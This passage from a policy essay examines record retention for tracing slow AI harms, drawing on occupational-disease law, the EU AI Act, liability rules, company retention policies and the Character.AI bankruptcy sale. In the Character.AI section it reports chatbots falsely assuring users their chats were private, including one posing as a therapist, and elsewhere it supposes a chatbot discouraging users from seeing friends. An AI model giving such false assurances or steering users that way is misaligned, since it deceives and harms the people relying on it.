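Several firms can also contribute to one product. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what an advanced model can do depends on its prompts, tools and surrounding systems. A harmful reply might therefore come from the developer's training, an app maker's instructions or the two combined. In the benefits case, the agency could blame the supplier, and the supplier could blame caseworkers who followed low scores without checking them.

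### When the product keeps changing

The nickel refinery altered its plant in 1923, long before anyone suspected a hazard. Hill reported that no man who started work after that year had developed cancer of the nose, and that these men had no excess of lung cancer. Researchers who knew when each man had started could therefore see that the danger came from the older conditions, even though they could not identify the substance responsible.

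New versions of a model could provide the same kind of evidence, but only if analysts know who used which version. Suppose the chatbot's 10 million users were divided equally among ten versions, and one version doubled the risk of depression while the others had no effect. The harmful version's million users would have 20,000 cases instead of 10,000. The total would again be 110,000, with an overall relative risk of 1.1. An analyst without version records would give every case a 9% probability of causation, when the correct figures would be 50% for users of the harmful version and zero for everyone else.

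Most users of an AI system move from one version to the next, so by the time a slow harm surfaces, tests of the current version might reveal no fault. If everyone moves on the same day, an analyst can only compare the periods before and after the switch, and can't separate the effect of the new version from that of other changes over the same time.

### When the accused party holds the records

People judged by an algorithm, like the victims of Horizon and Robodebt, can find it as hard to identify the cause of their harm as a patient injured under anaesthetic. The California judges in *Sindell* recalled a 1944 case in which such a patient sued several doctors and a nurse. The court in that earlier case inferred negligence and left the defendants to explain what they had done, because they had controlled everything in the operating room. Legislators can similarly let courts presume a defect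 when a company fails to produce evidence, but courts can then decide who pays without finding out what happened.

Researchers can measure an algorithm's bias when they have both its scores and the outcomes of the people it scored. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that a large US hospital used to choose patients for extra care. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Choosing patients by their health instead would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

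The researchers also explained the gap. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked them against cost alone would have found little wrong. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

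The study showed that the algorithm was faulty and why, but it did not identify which patients became sicker because they missed the extra care. Its results appeared about four years after its data ended, even though no one had to wait for a slow disease to develop.

### Possible remedies

Staggered release can provide a comparison group even when a system will eventually reach everyone. A provider or agency introduces the system in some regions first, ideally chosen at random, and compares them with the regions still waiting. This works well for fast harms, but when harms are slow, the comparison group gets the system before most of the harm has appeared. Suppose half the regions in the benefits case start six months after the rest, and each region scores all its claimants on its first day. Under the assumed latency curve, only 4% of the eventual evictions in the early regions would have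 happened before the late regions started. The early regions would have had more evictions for a while, but the gap would peak at about 22% of the eventual harm and then shrink towards zero.

Withholding the new system from a group of people for years avoids this problem. The group can be fairly small if everyone else serves as the comparison group. For the chatbot with 10 million users, withholding it from about 78,000 randomly chosen people would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%, if analysts could learn everyone's outcomes. However, people without access might use a rival chatbot, and they would still be exposed to AI through employers, schools and friends. Such a trial therefore measures the effect of one product and misses harm that reaches everybody. Withholding a system for years also becomes hard to justify once it is known to help people.

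Analysts can sometimes learn more about individuals from a trial by adding records of what people choose for themselves. Dawid and colleagues extend the aspirin example with a method developed by Jin Tian and Judea Pearl. The trial shows that 12% of people recover without aspirin. Suppose that in everyday life, 12% of all people with headaches skip aspirin and recover. That group accounts for everyone who would have recovered without aspirin, so aspirin must have cured every person who took it and got better. Real figures will rarely match exactly, but the method can still narrow the range of possible probabilities.

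Recording a version identifier with each conversation or decision would let analysts distinguish a faulty version from adjacent ones. It would also let a company prove that its product reached the market too late to have harmed someone, as one maker of the drug DES did. But an identifier that covers only the model leaves out the prompts and tools that Ziosi and colleagues describe, and no identifier records what the system did.

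Model forensics means testing a saved copy of an old model, as in the rerun of Claude Mythos 5. For a diffuse harm, such tests could show that a chatbot discouraged people from seeing friends, but not how many users followed that advice or whether following it made them depressed.

Market-share liability compensates people when nobody can identify the maker, but it fits AI poorly. All the companies in *Sindell* sold the same drug, DES, so a company's share of sales was a fair guide to its share of the harm. Chatbots differ, so a small company could cause most of the damage. The claimant must also sue companies that together hold a substantial share of the market, and in 1985 the Supreme Court of California decided that 10% of national DES sales was not enough. Richardson, a judge who dissented in *Sindell*, objected that the claimants could win without proof that any of the defendants had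 even probably caused their injuries. It is also uncertain whether any chatbot was involved in a given case of depression, whereas there was no doubt that DES caused the cancer characteristic of it.

Courts could instead apply the approach in *Heneghan* to that uncertainty and award each claimant damages in proportion to the probability that the product caused their harm. If the loss from each case of depression in the chatbot example is £10,000, each of the 110,000 people would receive about £909. The company would pay £100 million in total, which equals the losses in the 10,000 cases it caused. But those 10,000 people would recover only an eleventh of their losses, and the other 100,000 would be paid for depression that the chatbot did not cause. The total also depends heavily on the estimated relative risk. If half of the apparent increase came from differences between users and non-users,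 the company would pay twice the cost of the harm it caused.

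## How long laws and companies now keep records

A court can divide damages according to probability only if someone has kept the records needed to estimate that probability. The minimum time that records must legally be kept varies widely by type of record. These periods also start at different points, which can matter as much as their length.

| Record | Minimum period | Clock starts | Who holds it |
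|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace exposure records | 30 years | When the employer makes the record | Employer or its successor |
| US employees' medical records | 30 years | End of employment | Employer or its successor |
| EU lists of workers exposed to carcinogens | 40 years | End of exposure | Employer |
| UK health records of workers exposed to hazardous substances | 40 years | Last entry | Employer |
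| EU safety data on a medicine | 10 years | End of the medicine's authorisation | Manufacturer and regulators |
| EU documentation of a high-risk AI system | 10 years | Release of the system | Provider |
| California data from automated employment decisions | 4 years | The record or the decision, whichever is later | Employer |
| EU logs of a high-risk AI system | 6 months | When the system makes the log | Provider or user, whichever controls the log |

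### Dangerous work

Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule *Access to employee exposure and medical records*, an employer can discard the laboratory worksheets behind a dust measurement after one year if it keeps the result, the sampling method and a summary of the background data for 30 years. It can discard safety data sheets at any time if it keeps some record for 30 years of which substance it used, where and when. The equivalent for AI would be a record of which version ran in which product between which dates.

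OSHA first proposed a much shorter period, employment plus five years, because it worried that longer retention would burden employers and put employees' privacy at greater risk. OSHA's *Access to Employee Exposure and Medical Records* (1980), which announced the final rule, explains why the agency changed its mind. Witnesses at the hearings had asked for anything from 20 years to permanent retention, and one from the oil industry's trade association suggested 40 years. A doctor from the car workers' union warned that letting employers destroy records after five years could be a disastrous mistake for public health.

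OSHA conceded that no retention period was perfect. It relied on a 1964 cancer textbook that listed latencies of up to 75 years for skin cancer caused by mineral oil. According to the textbook, about ten years pass before anyone can demonstrate the effect of a new carcinogen on an exposed population. Cases peak 20 to 30 years after that, and the last ones appear after another 20 to 30. On that timetable, an employer could destroy the earliest exposure records at about the time cases peaked.

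It also argued that nobody could say which records would turn out to matter, because few of the thousands of chemicals in workplaces had been thoroughly tested for slow harms. Few AI products today have been thoroughly tested for slow harms either, so nobody can say which of their records will matter.

OSHA expected the retention rule to cost little. Its research counterpart, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), testified that creating records was a far larger burden than storing them, and some companies already kept theirs for decades. But the rule did not require companies to monitor exposure. At the time, only about 22% of industrial employees worked in plants that did so regularly, and the rule could do little for the rest.

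The 1980 rule also required employers to give NIOSH three months' notice before disposing of old records, so that it could preserve valuable ones, but the current text does not. An employer that closes without a successor has to tell only its current employees about their right to see the records, although work-related diseases are more likely to appear soon in former employees.

European periods are longer. The European Union's *Directive 2004/37/EC* (2004), which covers carcinogens at work, requires records to be kept for 40 years after exposure ends. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance *Record keeping* gives the same figure for hazardous substances in general. It distinguishes the health record from the medical record. The health record covers who the worker is, where they work, what hazards they have met and the results of their health checks, so it is close to an exposure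 record with a little outcome data. A minister told Parliament that asbestos rules from 2002 also required employers to keep health records for 40 years (Hansard, 2003). That is shorter than the Dutch median latency for mesothelioma, 49 years, although latency is counted from first exposure and the EU period from the last.

One set of UK rules, on infectious agents at work, bases how long records are kept on how long illness may take to appear. Employers must keep lists of exposed workers for 10 years after exposure ends, or for 40 if the infection can lie dormant, has a particularly long incubation period or goes undiagnosed until illness develops many years later. This is a sensible model for AI in principle, but it relies on doctors' knowledge of which infections are slow to appear, and no one yet has that knowledge about AI harms.

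EU law also allows for monitoring workers' health after exposure ends. A preamble to an amendment of the carcinogens directive, reproduced by EU Monitor, says that health surveillance of workers at risk should be able to continue if the responsible doctor or authority advises it. It cites the lack of consistent data on exposure.

### Medicines

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) requires manufacturers to keep safety data on a medicine for as long as it is authorised and for at least ten years afterwards. National regulators and the European Medicines Agency have the same duty. Documents that describe a company's general system for monitoring side effects must be kept for only five years after the company shuts that system down. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) amended other parts of the regulation but did not change these periods.

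Because the ten years begin when the authorisation ends, a company that sells a medicine for 40 years must keep its earliest safety data for at least 50 years. Ten years can still be too short for harms that appear slowly. If a drug like DES had lost its authorisation in 1971 under this rule, the manufacturer could have destroyed its files in 1981, nine years before the youngest daughters reached the median age of diagnosis. The files would have contained suspected reactions and studies, but no list of everyone who took the drug.

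### The AI Act

The AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. Such systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. An ordinary companion chatbot is not on the list, so its provider doesn't have to keep logs under these rules.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the logs must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

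Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, where they are under their control, for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. A regulator could argue that a system with slow effects needs a longer period, but six months is the only number in the text, and companies may well treat it as the standard.

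For ten years after a system's release, Article 18 requires its provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management records and the declaration that the system meets the law's requirements. These documents could show an investigator how the developer designed and tested the benefit model, but not what it did to any claimant. Because the period starts at release, the duty ends while a system used for twelve years is still in use, a problem the rule for medicines avoids.

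Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This monitoring checks whether the system still complies with the act, and it can stop when the system is withdrawn. The article does not require anyone to track what later happens to the people the system judged.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most disruptive events. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the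 cause. These deadlines suit sudden failures, but they may never begin to run when harm is spread across many cases and no single case looks like an incident.

None of the logging and documentation duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26, without changing their wording, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but these cover only high-risk systems. The rules defining those systems were postponed to the same dates, so in practice the two articles have little to apply to. The regulation also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

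A high-risk system released before the new dates falls under the act only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. According to the regulation's preamble, new copies of an old system are also exempt as long as the design stays the same.

The invented benefit model went into use on 1 March 2027, nine months before the duties begin. If the agency were in the EU and did not change the design, the act would not have required it to log the care worker's refusal that September. The requirement would start to apply to the agency in August 2030, 15 months after her eviction. A private company with an equally old and unchanged system could stay exempt indefinitely.

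The 2026 regulation did add one power to preserve evidence. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots. It can order a company to keep any data and documents the office needs to check compliance with the act. Such an order can preserve only what still exists when the office issues it. The office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the act. Its power to penalise a breach expires five years after the breach ends, possibly before a slow harm surfaces.

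The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, asks developers to keep a model's documentation for ten years after release. No US federal law sets a general retention period for AI logs. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years. That is eight times the AI Act's minimum, but it applies to a narrower set of uses.

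### Time limits for suing

How long records need to last for a lawsuit depends partly on how long people have to sue. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and the old law still covers earlier ones.

An injured person has three years to sue after they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. They must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, even if no one has noticed the harm by then. The ten-year limit extends to 25 years for a person who could not sue in time "due to the latency of a personal injury".

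The exception to the ten-year limit may not help when the delay comes from attribution. *Liability for defective products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, describes the exception as covering injuries whose symptoms are slow to emerge according to medical evidence. If someone became depressed in the second year after a chatbot's release but learned of evidence against the chatbot only in the twelfth, their symptoms were not slow to emerge, and a court could decide that the ten-year limit applies. Claims could realistically be lost this way, since attribution took about twenty years in the Horizon scandal.

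The 1985 law has the ten-year cut-off without the exception for latent injuries. EU Law Analysis (2025) discusses a case about French law on whether the cut-off violates the right to an effective remedy when a disease progresses slowly. The answer also matters for AI, because EU product liability claims over chatbot versions released before 9 December 2026 fall under the 1985 law.

Both cut-offs run from when the product went on the market, not from when a person was first exposed to it. Someone who starts using a product in its ninth year has about one year left to sue, or 16 if the injury is latent. A substantial modification restarts the period for the modified product. If software changes every few weeks, a court may need to know which update was substantial and which version the claimant used.

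In the invented case, the ten years would run out on 1 March 2037, about three years after the public inquiry identified the model as the cause. But the care worker probably could not use the directive to recover her losses, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not an unpaid benefit or a lost tenancy. She would have a claim only if the refusal had also harmed her health, for example by causing a medically recognised psychological injury.

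The European Union's new directive gives more help to claimants who cannot inspect how the product works. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company rebuts this. The claimant still has to show that the defect caused the damage, but the court will presume this if the damage is typical of the defect, or if scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the connection is likely. The 9% probability of causation in the earlier chatbot example would hardly count as likely.

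The directive's duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that lawfully deleted its logs after six months could say it has nothing to hand over, and a court might then have no reason to presume a defect. A competitor that kept the same logs for ten years and refused to produce them would face the presumption, so the directive could reward early deletion. But if a product never had the logging functions the law requires, the directive's preamble treats that as a breach of safety rules, which also leads to a presumption of defect.

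Companies have some incentive to keep evidence, because in most cases they can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. Old test results and monitoring data might be their only proof. But the incentive is stronger for records that make the company look careful, which are not necessarily the ones an injured person needs.

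The liability period for latent injuries is also longer than the retention period for any AI record in the table. A person whose illness appears 20 years after a high-risk system's release could still sue, but the provider could have legally destroyed the technical documentation ten years earlier, and the logs would be long gone.

### What AI companies keep

Outside the high-risk uses, companies mostly decide for themselves how long to keep records. Under its 2025 policies, OpenAI kept a ChatGPT conversation in the user's account until the user deleted it, then normally erased it from its systems within 30 days. When business customers used its models through the API, OpenAI generally kept inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for misuse.

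In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer policy to keep conversations for up to five years if users let it train models on them. It left its 30-day policy in place for everyone else. If its systems flagged a conversation as violating its rules, Anthropic could keep the conversation for up to two years and its safety classifier scores for up to seven. Google's Gemini app deleted conversations after 18 months by default in 2025. Google kept conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, even if the user deleted them.

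Conversations kept for years are an unrepresentative sample. Some come from users who allowed training on their conversations, and these users may differ from those who refused. Others were flagged because something in them looked dangerous at the time. If a user becomes dependent on a chatbot through hundreds of harmless-looking conversations, those conversations might never be flagged, and they could be gone within a month of the user deleting them.

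Some business customers negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company does not normally store prompts or answers after processing them. These contracts protect trade secrets and patients' privacy, but they leave the customer's own records as the only evidence of what the model wrote. If the customer is a small app maker that later goes bankrupt, those records may not exist.

Model weights can last much longer than conversations, but Anthropic's promise to save them does not protect them if the company fails. A US employer that closes must at least pass its worker exposure records to any successor.

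### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to start keeping all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and had argued that deletion could destroy evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. The requirement lasted a few months.

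The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary use of the programming interface, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September, after four and a half months, but OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside.

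OpenAI was evidently able to store the deleted conversations of a service with hundreds of millions of users. However, the court order could not recover anything the company had erased before May. It was issued for a copyright dispute and did not create an archive for studying harm. In a case about a slow harm, a similar order would come only after somebody had noticed the harm and sued, and by then the early conversations would probably be gone.

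### Limits on keeping personal data

Privacy law, by contrast, limits how long organisations may keep personal data. Under the storage-limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The rule sets no fixed number of years. It allows longer storage for archiving in the public interest, scientific research and statistics, if the organisation protects the people concerned. An organisation may also refuse a person's request to erase data when a law requires it to keep the data or when someone needs them for a legal claim.

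The GDPR does not rule out a 30-year exposure record for AI. But a company that keeps one has to state its purpose, and the possibility of some unknown future harm is a weak justification for storing everyone's conversations. A statute requiring a minimal record for a fixed period would give the company a stronger legal justification, as the carcinogens directive does for employers.

The GDPR still applies to records in which a company has replaced names with codes that someone can reverse. It stops applying if nobody can reverse the codes, but then researchers can't link a user to a later diagnosis or eviction.

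EU law sometimes allows companies to process sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity, to find out whether an AI system is biased. The EU's 2026 regulation extended this permission to more companies and systems, on condition that they delete the information when its retention period ends or once they have corrected the bias, whichever comes first. For example, an agency that uses health data to discover that its model wrongly refuses disabled claimants must delete that data once it has repaired the model, even though some of the people it wrongly refused may lose their homes only later.

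## How long traces and monitoring should last

In the EU, an employer's records of workers exposed to carcinogens must be kept 80 times as long as an operator's logs from a high-risk AI system. There is too little data on AI harms to tell which period suits AI better, and the question has received little attention. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring, recording and reporting out of their review of open problems to keep its scope manageable.

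The argument for keeping AI records for a long time has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI take years to appear.
2. Tracing such a harm to its cause takes records made at the time of the exposure.
3. Nobody can rebuild those records later.
4. Keeping the records costs less than losing them.

Each premise is true of only some harms and some records, so the argument supports keeping some traces for decades and deleting others fairly soon.

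### Do medical latencies apply to AI?

The longest delays in medicine come from biological processes, such as the series of rare changes that probably turns a cell cancerous. A conversation with a chatbot sets off no such process, so we can't use the mean delay of 48 years for mesothelioma in the Netherlands to estimate how long a chatbot's harms take to appear. The effect of a chatbot might even fade once a person stops using it, for example because they make new friends.

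When an AI system affects medical care, the time harm takes to surface depends partly on biology. If software leads a doctor to miss a bowel growth, the resulting cancer will take about as long to develop as any other cancer of that kind. If software recommended a drug like DES to pregnant women, the daughters it harmed would still fall ill at a median age of about 19. Records from a medical AI system should therefore last long enough to cover the slowest-developing disease the system could plausibly cause or overlook.

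Other harms could surface slowly because they accumulate. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that dependence on AI companions and loss of skill build up over months of use, so developers cannot detect them by checking individual replies before release. They add that developers tend to put off work on such harms because they surface slowly and are hard to attribute. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically documented the erosion of professional judgement in people who rely on AI early in their careers, which is one of the slowest harms they describe.

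That harm could plausibly stay hidden for years. A trainee auditor who lets a model do the checking might seem competent until a promotion requires her to make difficult judgements alone, so the delay would depend on how fast her firm promotes people. This is still a hypothesis. The trials of chatbot dependence lasted four weeks, and the fall in Polish doctors' detection rates appeared within three months. Studies this short can neither establish nor rule out delays of several years.

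Medicine's institutional delays are a better guide to AI than its other delays because they do not depend on biology. Newer drugs stayed on sale for a median of three years after the first report of harm, and official acceptance of Horizon's faults took about 20 years. A retention period has to run from the exposure to the day someone asks for the record, so even a harm that appears after a week can require records that are many years old.

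### What investigators can rebuild

Investigators can trace some harms without stored records, as with DES and Robodebt. Records matter more when the outcome is common or when the system's errors are irregular.

People can also reconstruct some exposures from memory. Korean patients could often remember when they had first encountered asbestos decades earlier. But few people had measured the asbestos fibres in the air of Korean workplaces, so Huh and colleagues could not take into account how much each patient had breathed in.

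Someone could similarly remember using a chatbot in 2027, and bank statements might show when the subscription began, but hardly anyone would remember which version they used or for how many hours. The care worker in the benefits case could not have reported even that she was exposed, because nobody had told her that a model scored her claim.

Saved model weights make up for some missing records, especially when a system bases its decisions on fixed data, such as an application still in an agency's files. They help less with a companion chatbot, because its replies depend on everything the user has written, which the weights do not contain. Weights are still worth saving because a company needs only one copy of each version, however many people use it.

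Users can keep their own copies of their conversations. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI told users they could export their data. This leaves the choice to the person with the most at stake, but people who do not suspect a slow harm have little reason to save evidence of it, and people ashamed of their dependence may delete it. A company could also claim that a user had altered the copy. To prevent that dispute, the company could keep a hash of each conversation, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. A court could then check the user's copy against the hash, and the company would not have to keep the conversation itself.

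Keeping full logs for a random sample of cases can preserve evidence of a fault while retaining far less personal data. If the agency had done this for 1% of the 50,000 claims from people with irregular earnings, the 500 logs would have included about 20 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals, which could have been enough to expose the fault. Sampling would have helped a claimant much less than a public inquiry, because the logs would have covered only about two of the 200 evictions that the model caused and almost certainly would not have included the care worker's.

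For chatbots, the sample should consist of users rather than separate conversations. A 1% sample of conversations would include about five from a user who had 500, too few to show dependence developing. But the sampled users would then bear the whole loss of privacy. A company could ask for volunteers, but people willing to have their conversations stored for years may differ from other users.

Courts and hospitals already record outcomes, but their records do not show who used which AI system. That gap can dilute a measured effect as heavily as it did in the DES registries. The exposure record, which is one of the smallest traces, is therefore also one of the hardest to replace.

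### How much of the evidence survives

Let *F*(*t*) be the share of eventual harms with a latency of no more than *t* years. If a company deletes each trace after *R* years, the trace will still exist when the harm is recognised in a share *F*(*R*) of cases. Investigators usually need it later than that. If they ask for it *L* years after the person recognises the harm, the share falls to

*F*(*R* − *L*)

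and to zero if *L* is as long as *R*.

Nobody has measured *F* for any harm from a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that delays are lognormally distributed with a median of two years and that their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. The dispersion factor is then about 2.7, which is higher than for the infections Sartwell studied but lower than for the times from launch to withdrawal for drugs. With a retention period of six months, about 8% of delays would fall within the period, because ln(0.5/2) is −1.39 and 8% of the standard normal distribution lies below that point.

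| Retention period | Trace exists when the harm is recognised | Trace exists 3 years later | Trace exists 6 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 years | 82% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 years | 95% | 89% | 76% |
| 20 years | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 30 years | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

The six-year column roughly matches the benefits case, where 73 months passed between the first evictions and the inquiry's finding. A five-year retention period seems ample if harm is traced as soon as it appears, but the records will be gone if the investigation starts six years later.

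The results also depend on the assumed median. If the median were five years instead of two, ten years of retention would cover 76% of harms when they are recognized, and 30 years would cover 96%. If it were six months, five years of retention would cover 99%.

For mesothelioma, the same calculation can use the Korean latencies, which Huh and colleagues describe as normally distributed (mean 33.7 years, standard deviation 13.8). A record kept for 30 years from first exposure would outlast the latency in 39% of cases, and one kept for 40 years in 68%. The normal distribution fits fairly well, with the middle 90% of latencies between 11 and 56 years, compared with 14 and 58 in the data. But the percentages are probably too high, because right truncation removes the longest delays. Among the Dutch patients, 40 years would have been enough for only one in five.

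Counting the retention period from the end of exposure helps considerably. If records must be kept for 40 years after last exposure, the first records of someone who worked with asbestos for ten years would be kept for 50 years, which covers 88% of the Korean latencies. This assumes that latency does not increase with time on the job, and Huh and colleagues found no clear link between the two.

If a company keeps chatbot logs for six months, it no longer has a record of a person's first use once six months have passed, even if that person still uses the chatbot every day. In the lognormal example, 92% of harms have a latency longer than six months, so the logs cannot link any of those cases to a first exposure.

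The surviving logs can also be misleading. An analyst who treated each user's oldest log as the start of exposure would record a latency of six months for each of those 92%, mistaking the company's deletion schedule for a property of the harm. If the chatbot changed as often as DeepSeek's, it would go through 19 versions in three years, and the logs of someone harmed after that time would cover about three of them. Saving each user's date of first use would correct the latency, and a dated list of versions would identify which ones the person used before the surviving logs begin. Recent logs can still show that a person is dependent on a chatbot, but not how the dependence began.

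### The privacy objection

OSHA expected storage to be a small burden on employers, and storing text is still a small burden today. Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words and take up roughly six megabytes. If ten million users wrote that much, their conversations would take up about 60 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. Audio, video and the logs of AI agents need much more space, but the most serious drawback of long retention is the loss of privacy.

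An archive of conversations would consist almost entirely of the private thoughts of people the chatbot never harmed. In the earlier example, a chatbot with 10 million users caused 10,000 extra cases of depression, so the company would have to store the conversations of 1,000 people for every case. All of them would bear the privacy risk immediately, but only a few would benefit, years later, and only if somebody looked for the harm.

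The longer a company stores a conversation, the more likely a breach is to expose it. If a company has a 2% chance each year of a breach that exposes its whole archive, a conversation stored for six months has a 1% chance of being exposed, one stored for five years about 10%, and one stored for 30 years about 45%. Longer retention also means that each breach exposes more conversations, and nobody can make them private again.

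Courts can demand archived records for purposes unrelated to safety. The order that forced OpenAI to preserve deleted conversations came from a copyright dispute. Police, employers and divorcing spouses could seek the same records. Because a company cannot promise users that it will defy a court order, only deleting the records protects users regardless of what a court later decides.

People who know this may also stop confiding in chatbots. Someone with a violent partner or thoughts of suicide might not ask for help if the company will store the question for 30 years. This harm would not appear in the archive. Other users would switch to services that store nothing, or to models they run on their own computers. If people with the most sensitive problems were the most likely to leave, the archive would become less useful for studying the harms that justified it.

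The bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI shows that a promise of privacy may give users little protection. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that the company stored every exchange on its servers, including conversations that lasted weeks or months. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot told them it would share nothing without their permission. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers from two consumer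 groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the terms. Giella reports that they said the sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats were linked to IP addresses, which can reveal a user's rough location, and to risk scores the company had given flagged users. The buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data. It could also have passed the data to a new owner without telling users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

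The states had set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data, but the company's standard contract for bidders included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was a new company whose financial backer was at first secret. Its $10 million deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from users, and the privacy promises made to users were to end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

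At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to review any sale involving accounts or chats, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer and said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. Even if the brand, apps and models were worth nothing, the winning bid would value each US account at only about $1.50.

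Leaving out the children's data is a clear gain for privacy, but it puts evidence at risk. Two of the three suicide lawsuits described earlier concerned young users of Character.AI. If the bankrupt company deletes its remaining data, someone who used the service at 13 and looks for an explanation of their troubles ten years later will find no record. Keeping the data is also risky, because there may soon be nobody to protect it.

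The privacy objection is strong enough to rule out a general requirement that companies keep all conversations for decades. In the lognormal example, keeping them for 30 years instead of 10 raises the share of traces that survive until the harm is recognized from 95% to over 99%, but it also raises the chance of exposure in a breach from 18% to 45%. The objection is much weaker for records that leave out what was said. A record that someone spent two hours a day with a romantic AI companion can still be embarrassing, but leaking it would do far less damage than leaking the conversations.

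### Holds, tiers and outside custody

The table applies four policies to the care worker's refusal of 10 September 2027. A hold is an order to stop deleting records, and here it begins with the charity analyst's signal in November 2031.

| Policy | What exists about her in November 2031 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for 30 years | Her full log | Greatest loss of privacy |
| Delete after six months unless there is a hold | Nothing | The signal comes too late |
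| Delete after five years unless there is a hold | Her full log, ten months before its deletion date | Fails if the signal takes longer than five years |
| Keep full logs for six months and exposure records for 30 years | The date and the version of the model | Does not show her score |

Keeping all records for a single long period is the easiest rule to enforce, because nobody has to decide which records matter or when a suspicion is serious enough to justify keeping them. The rule suits records of automated decisions better than conversations. When an agency scores a claimant, for example, it already has her income and address on file, the score takes up almost no space, and she has no copy of her own.

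A hold limits the loss of privacy to cases where somebody suspects a harm, but it can save only logs that haven't already been deleted. The signal in the benefits case came 56 months after launch. If the agency handled claims at a steady rate, a six-month retention period would leave logs for only the most recent 11% or so. Six months can be too short even for a harm that happens in a day, as it would have been for Claude's January intrusion.

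Holds on deletion work better when complaints come early, as they did with Horizon. But the organisation under suspicion should not decide when a hold begins, since the Post Office was still prosecuting branch managers years after they first complained. A regulator could set the trigger in advance, such as a number of similar complaints or a threshold in a sequential test. The threshold can be lower than the one for withdrawing a product, because a false alarm only delays deletion. Each hold should expire unless someone renews it. Otherwise, a series of weak signals would make short-term storage permanent.

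Tiers give each kind of trace its own period. One possible scheme, with coverage taken from the lognormal example, is:

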